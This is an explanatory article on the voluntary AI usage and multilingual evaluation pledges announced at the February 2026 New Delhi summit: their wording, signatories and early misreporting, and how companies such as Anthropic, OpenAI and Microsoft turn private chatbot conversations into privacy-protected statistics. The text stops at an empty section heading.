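# The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

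## The summit and the announcement

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are two voluntary pledges made by a group of AI companies, most of them foreign and some Indian, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. The companies pledged to publish statistics on how people use their AI systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultural settings. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced both pledges on the fourth day of the summit. The moderator who introduced him omitted "Impact" from the name, but the minister included it, and news reports have since used both versions.

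Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. A frontier model one year can be ordinary the next. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty of its own. A company that breaks one may damage its reputation or face awkward questions at the next meeting, but no regulator can fine it for breaking the promise itself. The Global South is a loose name for the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific. The grouping is more political and economic than geographical, so it includes India, which is north of the equator, but not Australia, which is south of it.

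### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

New Delhi was the fourth stop in a series of international AI summits that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England. The first summit focused on extreme risks, including threats to human survival. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and governments and companies agreed that states would test next-generation models before release, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. In Seoul, in May 2024, a smaller group of governments called for an international network of AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that study and test advanced models. Sixteen companies also signed voluntary safety commitments there, the closest precedent for the New Delhi pledges. The Paris summit of February 2025 turned to sustainability,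 human rights and access to infrastructure. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse its closing statement. The American vice president wanted more talk of AI's opportunities and less European regulation, and the British government found the statement unclear on global governance and too weak on national security.

Singh and colleagues counted 15 uses of the phrase "AI safety" in the Bletchley summit's declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. Word counts are a crude measure because the documents differ in length and purpose, but the decline is clear. The summits' names changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute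 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

India contributed to this turn before it became host. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. In December 2025 the two countries held a preview of the New Delhi meeting at the United Nations in New York. The Indian government's press office announced it under the title "From Action to Impact" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). India added a focus on who gets to use capable models once they are built, in which languages, and with what effect on farming, health care, schools and jobs. The organisers arranged the summit around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups. The groups, one of which still had "safe" in its name, covered subjects from workforce skills to energy use.

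### The morning of 19 February

The summit ran from 16 to 21 February, a day longer than planned, at Bharat Mandapam, a large convention centre in New Delhi. It combined a diplomatic meeting with a trade exhibition of more than 300 exhibitors. Digital India's *Archive Press Releases* reports the government's figures of about 600,000 visitors and delegations from more than 100 countries. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, put attendance at over 500,000 across five days. By either count, it was a very different kind of event from Bletchley, and most visitors had nothing to do with the diplomacy. The organisers closed the venue to the public on the 19th, the day set aside for heads of state and government.

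Modi inaugurated the summit that day, and Macron gave an address. The companies' pledges came directly after Macron, in a fifteen-minute slot. According to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw spoke for under three and a half minutes, including his invitations to the stage. He asked for the commitments to be shown on the screen and said there were two, but then listed four. The third and fourth repeated the second, one adding "real-world use cases" and the other adding "especially in the global south".

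There are only two pledges. The news agency report of the same day, IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), gives two titles and a description of each. The minister probably read several lines of one slide as separate items, though the transcript neither confirms this nor rules it out. The slip matters because the summary published alongside the transcript lists four areas of commitment, which could lead readers to think there are two more pledges. The transcript also misspells the names of three of the Indian participants, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, as "Bharat Jain, Jani, and Socket", and the summary treats Bharat Jain as a person.

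Vaishnaw then called the company leaders to the stage by first name only: Sundar, Sam, Dario, Brad and eight more. IT Voice's *Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) identifies some of them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alexandr Wang of Meta. None of the twelve spoke during the session. The minister invited Modi to join them for a photograph and closed by thanking the "tech leaders". The photograph shows that the heads of several rival companies were willing to support the pledges publicly alongside a prime minister, but not how they meant to carry them out. The speech included no deadline, method or arrangement for checking compliance.

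According to The Asia Group's summary, the written pledges commit the companies to publishing their findings on AI use by the next AI summit. On the day of the announcement, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, told a session in New Delhi that Switzerland would host the 2027 summit in Geneva. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, from the Swiss communications office OFCOM, has since given the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027, which leaves the companies sixteen months from the announcement. The Swiss hosts have also put "safe use" back among the summit's stated priorities, so the companies may report to a meeting somewhat different in tone from the one in New Delhi.

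### What India wanted

Vaishnaw told the hall that the commitments put India "at the forefront of building a global south-led perspective on AI governance". *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, a report in DT Next from another Indian news agency, PTI, includes the same sentence, so this part of the transcript is accurate. He said this perspective balances innovation with equity and real-world impact.

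India was partly seeking standing. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) judged that the summit raised the country's position in debates over how to govern AI by widening a discussion that earlier hosts had centred on safety. Singh and colleagues write of a "third way" between the competing visions of the major AI powers, one that would advance the priorities of developing countries. On this account, India is offering the rest of the Global South a say in discussions whose agenda had been set by a few rich countries and their companies.

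India also had domestic aims. IANS reported that at the opening ceremony Vaishnaw spoke of India working on every layer of the technology, which the agency lists as applications, models, computing power, talent and energy. Indian officials call this sovereignty, meaning the ability to build and run AI on the country's own data and machines without relying too heavily on outsiders. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that took part in the pledges, launched a large language model for 22 Indian languages the same week. The heads of Indian developers also stood in a row with Altman and Pichai, which implicitly supported the case for sovereignty. India wanted investment too, and Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of it to go into AI and related technology in the country over the next two years, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*,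 an article for *Fortune*.

The Global South led the choice of subjects. The two pledges deal with jobs, skills and neglected languages, which one would expect a large developing country to put first. But it did not hold most of the power at the summit. According to Nolan, the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The best-known people on the stage ran American companies. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Nolan that anyone who saw only the photo opportunities would think the summit was about Silicon Valley's impact in India. He added that away from the cameras he had found real appetite for open-source and locally made AI.

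The American government came with a rival idea of sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his address and urged other countries to build on American technology. On 20 February, the day after Vaishnaw's announcement, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals. This was a little at odds with talk of a third way. The Asia Group interprets the move as hedging, since India has kept up separate mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia, and this seems about right. India was trying to speak for countries that depend on foreign AI while securing its own access to it.

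### The New Delhi Declaration

The summit also produced the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which people easily confuse with the companies' commitments because both are voluntary, came out of the same week, and have "New Delhi" and "Impact" in their names. Governments and two international organisations endorsed the Declaration, and no company is a party to it. The governments that endorsed it took on no duty to ensure that the companies keep their commitments.

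Vaishnaw announced the commitments on Thursday 19 February. The Declaration, which observers had expected on Friday, appeared late on Saturday the 21st, although its text is dated Thursday.

The full text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section for each of the seven working groups, and its wording is mild. The endorsers "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is about giving more countries access to computing power and other basic resources, and a Global AI Impact Commons, a shared collection of successful AI applications that others could copy. They "recognize the development of" a Trusted AI Commons, which is meant to pool testing tools and benchmarks. All three are voluntary. Some accounts make the document sound firmer than it is. The Asia Group, for instance, describes the Charter as committing nations to expand access, whereas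 the Declaration presents it as a "voluntary and non-binding framework". Singh and colleagues count only twenty-five countries and organisations that had endorsed the Charter itself.

The Declaration does not mention the companies' pledges. Its closest reference is a brief mention, in the section on security, of the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Some ninety governments backed the Declaration, but that does not mean they backed the commitments.

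That backing was broad. China, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom all endorsed the Declaration, though the last two had not endorsed the closing statement in Paris, which drew about 60 endorsements. Singh and colleagues credit Indian diplomacy with balancing divergent approaches. The Asia Group points to the non-binding form, which made joining easier. These explanations can both be true, but the second probably matters more, because a government gives up very little by taking note of something.

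Reports give different numbers of endorsers, mainly because the list kept growing after the release. The first official figure was 88, which Vaishnaw broke down in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) into 86 countries and two international organisations. The two are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a United Nations agency that finances farming in poor regions. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) gives the figure as 89 just after midnight GMT on 23 February. The copy in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) shows the list at that stage, with Bangladesh already on it. On 24 February the government announced that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined since the release, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global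 organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's current list has one more name, Colombia.

| Count as of | Total | Countries | Organisations | Added since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2026 | 88 | 86 | 2 | |
| 23 February 2026 | 89 | 87 | 2 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February 2026 | 91 | 89 | 2 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| Current ministry list | 92 | 90 | 2 | Colombia |

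Two other published figures result from counting differently. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives "89 countries and the EU". This is consistent with the count of 91 if IFAD is left out, so it is unrelated to the earlier total of 89. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice.

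## What the text promises and who signed

The companies' pledges are set out in an official document. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a paper on testing AI for dangerous capabilities in languages other than English, links to a PDF of it. Several signatories belong to the Forum, an industry body. The most detailed press account is news agency PTI's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), which the Indian news site ThePrint carried on the day of the announcement. PTI's wording of the pledges may differ from the original.

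PTI's version is probably close to the original. It keeps legal qualifiers such as "(where relevant)", and in several places it prints "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, a common error when software converts images to text. Someone at PTI therefore seems to have copied from the document itself. Other accounts support the most important clause. Kumar (2026), in the *Sunday Guardian*, reports the same promise to publish statistics based on anonymised and aggregated data, and The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) gives the same deadline.

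The choice of verb matters a great deal in pledges of this kind. A company that "recognises" something agrees that it is true or worthwhile but doesn't promise to act. A company that "will work to" do something promises effort, and almost any effort satisfies that promise. Only a plain "will" commits the company to an act that outsiders can later look for. PTI's account, sorted by verb, is as follows.

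| | Usage pledge | Multilingual pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories "recognise" | that good measures of how AI is spreading shed light on the future of work, support policy on training and education, allow comparison over time and help adoption | that support across languages helps to democratise AI, and that partnerships with governments and local groups that have data and expertise, or may develop them, are valuable |
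| Signatories "will work to" | enhance analysis of global AI adoption for economic purposes | advance the evaluation of AI systems for global contexts |
| Signatories "will" | publish statistics drawn from usage data, directly or through international efforts | evaluate their systems on a subset of languages and cultural contexts, and collaborate locally on tests for underrepresented ones |
| Deadline | the next AI summit | none |

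### The usage pledge

The usage pledge, titled "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", contains the only dated promise in PTI's account. The signatories promise to publish statistics drawn from records of how people use their systems by the next summit, in June 2027. The data must be anonymised, aggregated and "taxonomized", meaning that companies remove identifying details, combine many people's use into totals, and sort it into a fixed list of categories such as occupations or work tasks.

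This commitment can be checked, since a company will either have published such figures by then or not, but it is easy to meet. PTI's account includes no minimum number of categories, countries or users, and no rule about which products or months the figures must cover. A single page giving the shares of conversations about computer code and about homework would arguably be enough. The work doesn't have to be new either, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of how people use their chatbots in 2025, before the summit.

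The signatories also recognise the value of "meaningful comparison over time". Such a comparison needs at least two sets of figures sorted the same way, but the pledge requires only one. Comparing companies would require shared categories, which PTI's account does not mention. If Google sorted its data by occupation and Microsoft by type of task, nobody could simply add up the results.

Companies may publish "either directly or (where relevant) through contributions to international efforts". In its account, PTI does not name these efforts or explain when they are relevant. A company could therefore give its figures to an international organisation and publish nothing under its own name. If the organisation released only combined totals, readers might not be able to tell who had contributed what. There is still a good case for this route, because combined figures in one set of categories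 could be more useful to a labour ministry than eleven reports that do not match, and a small Indian developer can hardly produce a study of global adoption by itself.

Everything the companies publish must also be "consistent with user privacy commitments". Few people would want the clause removed, since the statistics come from private conversations. But the companies write their own privacy commitments, and a developer that has promised business customers not to analyse their data could leave business use out of its statistics, which would be a serious omission from figures meant to inform policy on jobs.

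### The multilingual pledge

The multilingual pledge, officially titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", is looser. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The signatories will evaluate their systems on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts". PTI's account gives no minimum size for the subset and no rule for choosing it, so by that account two languages would be enough. Some limit is unavoidable, because people speak more than 7,000 languages, according to Frontier Model Forum, and most benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) for multilingual safety cover between 10 and 20 of them.

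The languages need not be neglected ones either. In PTI's account, the word "underrepresented" appears in a different clause, under which the companies will work with "local ecosystems" (presumably universities, start-ups and community groups) to develop and apply tests. Taken literally, the wording would allow a company to satisfy both clauses by running its own evaluations in French and Japanese and joining one small project on an Indian language such as Santali. No large developer is likely to do so little, since most of them want customers in India.

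Companies also keep "flexibility on the choice of tools, benchmarks, as well as AI systems prioritised". They have a fair reason to want this, since good tests do not yet exist for many languages, and developers replace their models every few months, so a benchmark fixed in February 2026 could soon have become useless. The drawback is that a company could test an older model, or one that few people in the relevant country use, and choose the benchmark on which that model does best.

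The largest gap is that the multilingual pledge, as PTI reports it, does not require companies to publish their results. It requires them only to evaluate and collaborate, whereas the usage pledge requires publication. A company could test its chatbot in Tamil, keep poor scores to itself and still meet the pledge, and outsiders could not distinguish it from a company that had tested nothing. The Asia Group expects signatories to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but the clauses PTI reports do not mention any such channel. Companies also have no duty to fix the problems their tests reveal. PTI reports only that they "aspire" to better performance for users around the world.

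India's IT ministry described the pledge in firmer terms than the clauses PTI reported. According to Global Government Forum, the ministry said that organisations and governments will collaborate to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages, with the aim of improving AI for "diverse populations" within India. In PTI's clauses, the companies only recognise the value of partnerships with governments, and India is not mentioned. The phrase "especially in the Global South" comes from Vaishnaw's speech, while PTI's clauses refer to "users across the globe" and "global contexts". The minister was presenting the pledges to an Indian audience and had good reason to stress India's concerns, but companies are more likely to hold themselves to the document than to the speech.

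### Measurable outcomes

The companies have promised to do some measuring, which is worthwhile, but PTI's account of the commitments contains no target, baseline or minimum. It is therefore too generous to call the commitments a push for measurable outcomes, as people often do. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, for instance, presents them as a framework for tracking AI adoption and enhancing AI's performance across languages and cultures. Measuring an outcome requires knowing what to count, where the count started (the baseline) and how far it should move (the target). A pledge with all three might be that by 2028 a company's main model will answer medical questions in Bengali and Swahili almost as accurately as in English, starting from a gap of fifteen percentage points in 2026.

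The usage pledge has no target, which is reasonable. Its purpose is to find out how people use AI. Nobody knows what share of teachers or accountants ought to be using a chatbot, so it would be odd for a company to aim at a particular number. A minimum standard for the data, such as a breakdown by country, would still have helped. Global usage figures alone would be of little use to an Indian official planning training courses.

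The stated purpose of the multilingual pledge is to make AI work well across languages, so the natural measure of success is how much performance improves in neglected languages. Signatories could have agreed to publish a score for each language they tested and to report it again a year later. This would have let outsiders see a trend while leaving signatories free to choose the tests.

The companies' earlier promises in Seoul were voluntary too, and heavily hedged. According to ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, the signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models and the companies' adherence to their own safety frameworks. A company could answer that outsiders play no part, but it would still have to answer. PTI's account of the New Delhi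 text includes no equivalent requirement.

### The signatories

The Asia Group gives the longest list of signatories. It has twelve entries but counts Anthropic twice, so it names eleven organisations, seven foreign and four Indian. TelecomLive names nine of the eleven and omits Amazon and Cohere. It introduces its list with "includes", so the omission is weak evidence that those two did not sign.

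| Signatory | Based in | Known for | Leader called to the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | Gemini | Sundar Pichai |
| OpenAI | United States | ChatGPT | Sam Altman |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Dario Amodei |
| Microsoft | United States | Copilot | Brad Smith |
| Meta | United States | the Meta AI assistant | Alexandr Wang |
| Amazon | United States | cloud computing, Nova models | David Zapolsky (probably) |
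| Cohere | Canada | models for businesses | Joelle Pineau (probably) |
| Sarvam AI | India | models for Indian languages | Pratyush Kumar (probably) |
| BharatGen | India | publicly funded Indian models | Ganesh Ramakrishnan (probably) |
| Gnani.ai | India | speech recognition | Bharath Shankar (probably) |
| Soket | India | language models | Abhishek Upperwal (probably) |

The last column is partly inferred, because Vaishnaw used only first names. ANI's *Global unity at Bharat Mandapam* (2026) places Pichai, Altman, Wang and Amodei in that day's group photograph, and Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* reports that Brad Smith of Microsoft spoke at the summit. The other matches are based on first names and the posts these people hold. "Ganesh" is the least certain match, since the head of Gnani.ai is also named Ganesh, but the list of organisations is the same either way.

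The minister called twelve names, and these matches account for eleven, leaving only "Andrew". This may be Andrew Jackson, the chief AI officer of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 (2026) quotes him in its announcement of an agreement signed on the sidelines of the summit. The second "Anthropic" in The Asia Group's list may be a mistake for a twelfth organisation, possibly G42, but this is a guess. Neither The Asia Group nor TelecomLive lists G42, and Jackson's first name and presence at the summit are weak evidence that it signed, so eleven is the best-supported number.

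The photograph does not help much in establishing who signed, since appearing in it was not the same as signing. *How Modi’s AI handholding moment backfired* (O'Brien, 2026) and Reuters' *Modi's AI unity pose turns awkward for Altman and Amodei* (2026) both report thirteen technology leaders on stage with the prime minister. The thirteenth may have been Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Vaishnaw had not called his name, but *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) includes him in a line-up pictured with Modi that day. If so, Google had two people on stage.

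Few people would call Gnani.ai's speech recognition or Soket's models "frontier" AI. Vaishnaw himself seemed to separate the two groups when he spoke of "leading frontier AI companies, along with India's own innovators". The work a pledge requires also differs between the groups. Testing in Indian languages is extra work for an American company but ordinary product development for Sarvam. The usage pledge may be harder for the Indian signatories, which have fewer users to count and smaller research staffs.

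### Who is missing

All seven foreign signatories were among the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul. The other nine are absent from The Asia Group's list: xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi. Some of these matter little for statistics on everyday use, but xAI runs the widely used chatbot Grok, and Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models.

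Mistral was represented at the summit, where its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote. According to Nolan, he argued that every organisation running AI needs control of its own "turn-on and turn-off button" and should not depend on suppliers who could cut it off. That argument conflicts with neither pledge. It is unclear why Mistral and xAI are not on the list, and since the press coverage has no complete official list, one of them may have joined without being reported.

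No Chinese company is on the list either. Only one Chinese frontier developer, Zhipu.ai, had signed in Seoul, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Perrigo describes China as all but absent from the New Delhi summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, and calls the country India's strategic adversary. The holiday can explain the low attendance, but it is a poor explanation for the missing signatures because a company can sign from anywhere. Beijing also endorsed the governments' Declaration, so it did not object to the summit's general aims.

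These absences limit what the usage pledge can reveal about AI adoption across the global economy, which the signatories say they want to understand. Their statistics will miss anyone who uses Grok, Mistral's assistant or a Chinese chatbot such as DeepSeek's. Those users may well differ from ChatGPT or Claude users in where they live and what they can afford. Publishing more figures from the same eleven organisations would not correct for any such difference.

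India's largest AI investors, Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio, did not sign either. They pledged $110 billion at the summit, and The Asia Group reports that they plan AI services in 22 languages. Reliance is better known for building data centres than for training models, so its absence from a list of developers is less surprising than xAI's. But if those services reach the hundreds of millions of people with Jio phone contracts, they could become one of the main ways Indians use AI.

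### Errors in early reports

Several mistakes from the day of the announcement are still circulating. The most common mistake is in the names of the Indian participants. PTI reported that the minister named "Sarvam, Bharatjan, Yani and Soket", and outlets such as the magazine Outlook Business reprinted the error. "Bharatjan" should be BharatGen and "Yani" should be Gnani.ai, and The Asia Group gives both names correctly. PTI's reporter seems to have spelled them by ear from what the minister said on stage.

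The Statesman's *New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments* (2026) wrongly reported that "participating nations" had agreed to the commitments. The mistake probably comes from confusion with the governments' Declaration, which was still being negotiated. It is the most misleading of these errors because readers could conclude that states were now obliged to publish usage data or make companies publish it.

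The belief that there are four commitments comes from a mistake Vaishnaw made on stage. PTI's report helps explain the mistake by quoting the second commitment as a single sentence about making AI work "across languages, cultures and real-world use cases, especially in the Global South". The minister's third and fourth items are parts of that sentence.

Nolan summarises both pledges accurately, but under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". Neither is about safety in the sense of the earlier summits, and Perrigo observed at the time that the commitments did not overtly mention those summits' work on AI risks. The multilingual pledge would cover testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hindi, which would be a safety evaluation, but it would also cover testing whether the chatbot's Hindi is grammatical.

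## How private conversations become published statistics

To meet the usage pledge, a company has to turn many private conversations into a table of percentages without revealing what any one person said. The best-documented method is Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in the paper *Clio* in December 2024. Similar software for sorting other kinds of text already existed, and several AI companies now have systems of their own. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) examined the method's weaknesses in *CLIOPATRA*, and chose Clio for their tests because they found no comparable system with adequate documentation. Anthropic has since renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights.

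### From a conversation to a percentage

Suppose a bookkeeper in Nagpur asks Claude why a client's tax return does not add up, and pastes in the client's name and accounts. Anthropic processes a random sample of conversations, which may include this one. Tamkin and colleagues used a million conversations to find the most common uses of Claude, and estimated that processing 100,000 costs $48.81, which even the smallest Indian signatory could afford. Staff time is probably the larger expense. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies for the system. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the work as slow and resource-intensive, partly because of the legal and privacy reviews.

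Next, a language model reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user wanted and which language they used. It is instructed to leave out anything that could identify someone, so it might record the bookkeeper's request as "find an error in a small firm's tax return". Tamkin and colleagues also count details that point to a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as private. No employee reads the original conversations during this kind of research.

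The software then converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard procedure called k-means groups descriptions whose numbers are close together. Another model writes a title and a short summary for each group, again without personal details. Anthropic discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a final model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private data in the final groups.

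Groups formed in this way can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. But they fit the pledge less well, because the pledge calls for "taxonomized" data and the groups are created anew from each sample. For its reports on the economy, Anthropic therefore also matches conversations to O*NET, a US government database that lists the typical tasks of about a thousand occupations. The bookkeeper's request would probably match a task about checking accounts. O*NET assigns such tasks to bookkeeping clerks, who belong to the wider group of office and administrative workers. Anthropic can publish the share of conversations for the task, the occupation or the wider group.

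O*NET's main advantage is that economists already have wage and employment figures for its occupations. But it describes American jobs, and a man in Bihar who farms two acres and drives a rickshaw between harvests fits none of its categories well.

### Groups too small to publish

A minimum group size is the simplest of these protections and has the largest effect on who appears in the results. For example, a company might sample 1,000 conversations from a country with four regions and publish nothing about groups of fewer than 50.

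| Region (invented) | Conversations in the sample | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| North | 640 | 64% |
| Coast | 300 | 30% |
| Hills | 48 | withheld |
| Islands | 12 | withheld |

The rule protects the islanders. If the company published their 12 conversations by topic and one concerned bankruptcy, the neighbours might guess whose it was. But the rule also removes the Hills, which account for almost 5% of all usage, from the published figures. More data is lost as the figures become more detailed. If the Coast's 300 conversations were spread evenly over ten work tasks, each task would have 30, and the company could publish nothing about what people on the Coast use AI for.

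Rare languages drop out of the published figures in the same way. A language used in one of every 5,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in a sample of 100,000. The company would need to sample 250,000 conversations to expect 50 in that language. It could also draw extra conversations in that language or combine several months, and neither would cost much at the prices Tamkin and colleagues give. So if a language is missing from the published figures, that is partly the company's choice, unless the language has too few users for any sample to be large enough.

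A copy of Anthropic's data notes hosted on the data-sharing site Baselight lists minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for an American state. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) announces a plan to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially in future studies. This will protect people better, but it will also exclude more small groups from the published statistics unless the samples grow too.

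Readers can sometimes work out a withheld figure from the published ones. If the Hills had 50 conversations and the Islands 10, the company would publish 64%, 30% and 5%, which leaves 1% for the Islands. Anthropic acknowledges this and treats it as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI publishes its statistics on ChatGPT under the name Signals. The first version had data up to December 2025. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), updated in late October, extends the series to September 2026. Anyone may reuse the current data if they credit the source (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, 2026).

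OpenAI classifies single messages instead of whole conversations. According to the notes released with the first version, it samples 100,000 messages a month from the consumer accounts of people who give their age as 18 or over. Software removes personal details, and a model then classifies each message by topic, by whether it concerns work, and by whether the user is asking a question, requesting a task or expressing a view. For American messages only, a model also assigns one of O*NET's "intermediate work activities", which are broader than its tasks, and OpenAI groups the rare ones under "Other". The notes also list separate breakdowns for India, but OpenAI used them only for a chart and left them out of the downloadable files.

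OpenAI also adds random errors to its counts before it calculates the percentages. This technique, called differential privacy, limits what anyone can infer about a particular message from the published figures. The strength of the protection depends on a number, ε (epsilon), which OpenAI set at 2. Apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions, this means that adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. The limit is moderate but mathematically guaranteed. Clio has no such guarantee, and Tamkin and colleagues found these guarantees difficult to apply to written summaries. OpenAI's guarantee covers individual messages rather than people, so someone who sends hundreds of messages about one illness has weaker protection than someone who sends only one.

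Random errors distort small counts the most. An error of 30 messages hardly matters in a group of 20,000, but it makes a count of 40 nearly meaningless. This method therefore does not produce useful figures for the rare languages that a minimum group size would exclude.

### Usage per person

Large countries tend to have more usage simply because they have more people. To correct for this, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, introduced a usage index:

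usage index = country's share of Claude usage ÷ country's share of the working-age population

An index of 1 means that a country's share of Claude usage equals its share of the working-age population (ages 15 to 64). A country with 1% of usage and 2% of that population has an index of 0.5. India's index was 0.27 in that report.

The index is relative, so it can fall while usage rises. If the country in the example doubled its conversations while the world total tripled, its share would drop from 1% to about 0.67% and its index from 0.5 to 0.33. An official who saw only the index might conclude that AI use had fallen. The index also does not count people, since a thousand conversations could come from a thousand students or from ten programmers.

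OpenAI publishes only a ranking of countries by messages per inhabitant. Dividing by the whole population lowers the position of countries with many children, and the ranking does not show whether a country is 1% or 50% behind the one above it.

Microsoft takes a different approach. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates what share of working-age people use AI at all. It uses no conversations, only records of visits to AI services from Windows devices whose owners agree to share diagnostic information. The services include Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek, so this method also counts some people who use chatbots from companies that are not signatories. But the records don't show what anyone asked, and it is doubtful that these figures alone, without categories of use, would meet the pledge.

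This example uses invented numbers to show how the estimate works. Suppose 25% of a country's Windows users visit AI services. Few people there own a computer, so the researchers multiply by 0.4 and get 10% of working-age people. They infer from general web traffic that phone use is 1.5 times as high, which gives another 15%. Some people use both, so the researchers estimate the overlap by multiplying the two shares (10% × 15% = 1.5%) and subtract it from the total, which leaves 23.5%.

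The overlap calculation assumes that using AI on a computer makes someone neither more nor less likely to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues concede that the real overlap is probably larger, which would make their estimates slightly too high. The step from computers to phones is a bigger worry for India because most Indians go online by phone, so much of the country's estimate depends on an assumption that the researchers describe as difficult to validate.

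If an unusually small share of a country's users agree to share their data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft mixes the country's figure with the global average. If half as many agree as is typical, the two figures count equally, so a measured 40% and a global average of 20% become 30%. Countries with too little traffic get a regional figure. In the 2025 paper, Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, had the same 8.71% as Benin and Mali. Our World in Data republishes newer Microsoft figures in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) and warns about such identical values in Sub-Saharan Africa. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) continues the series, covering the first quarter of the year.

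### Re-identification

The worst failure would be for someone to trace a published figure or summary back to a person. Before releasing the results of its 2026 research programme, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try. According to Anthropic, they could not identify any user. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project, because the summary repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. This prompted the plan to raise the minimum group size.

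Annamalai and colleagues got a more worrying result on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations. They assumed an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and who could plant conversations in the data. In up to 65% of cases, the attacker could recover the person's medical history from the published summaries.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes a sample's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic and then get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that the audit did not account for this. They want formal guarantees like those differential privacy offers.

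They are right about the audit, which tested only what an outsider could do with published material. But their experiment did not include the hardest step, getting enough planted conversations into a random sample of real Claude traffic. The danger to an ordinary user is probably small at present because the attack is laborious, but attackers can automate that kind of work.

A simpler defence for the usage pledge is to publish only percentages in fixed categories. The attack depends on written summaries, so percentages alone give an attacker far less information. The requirement for "taxonomized" data may therefore protect privacy as well as make the figures more useful.

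### Wrong labels

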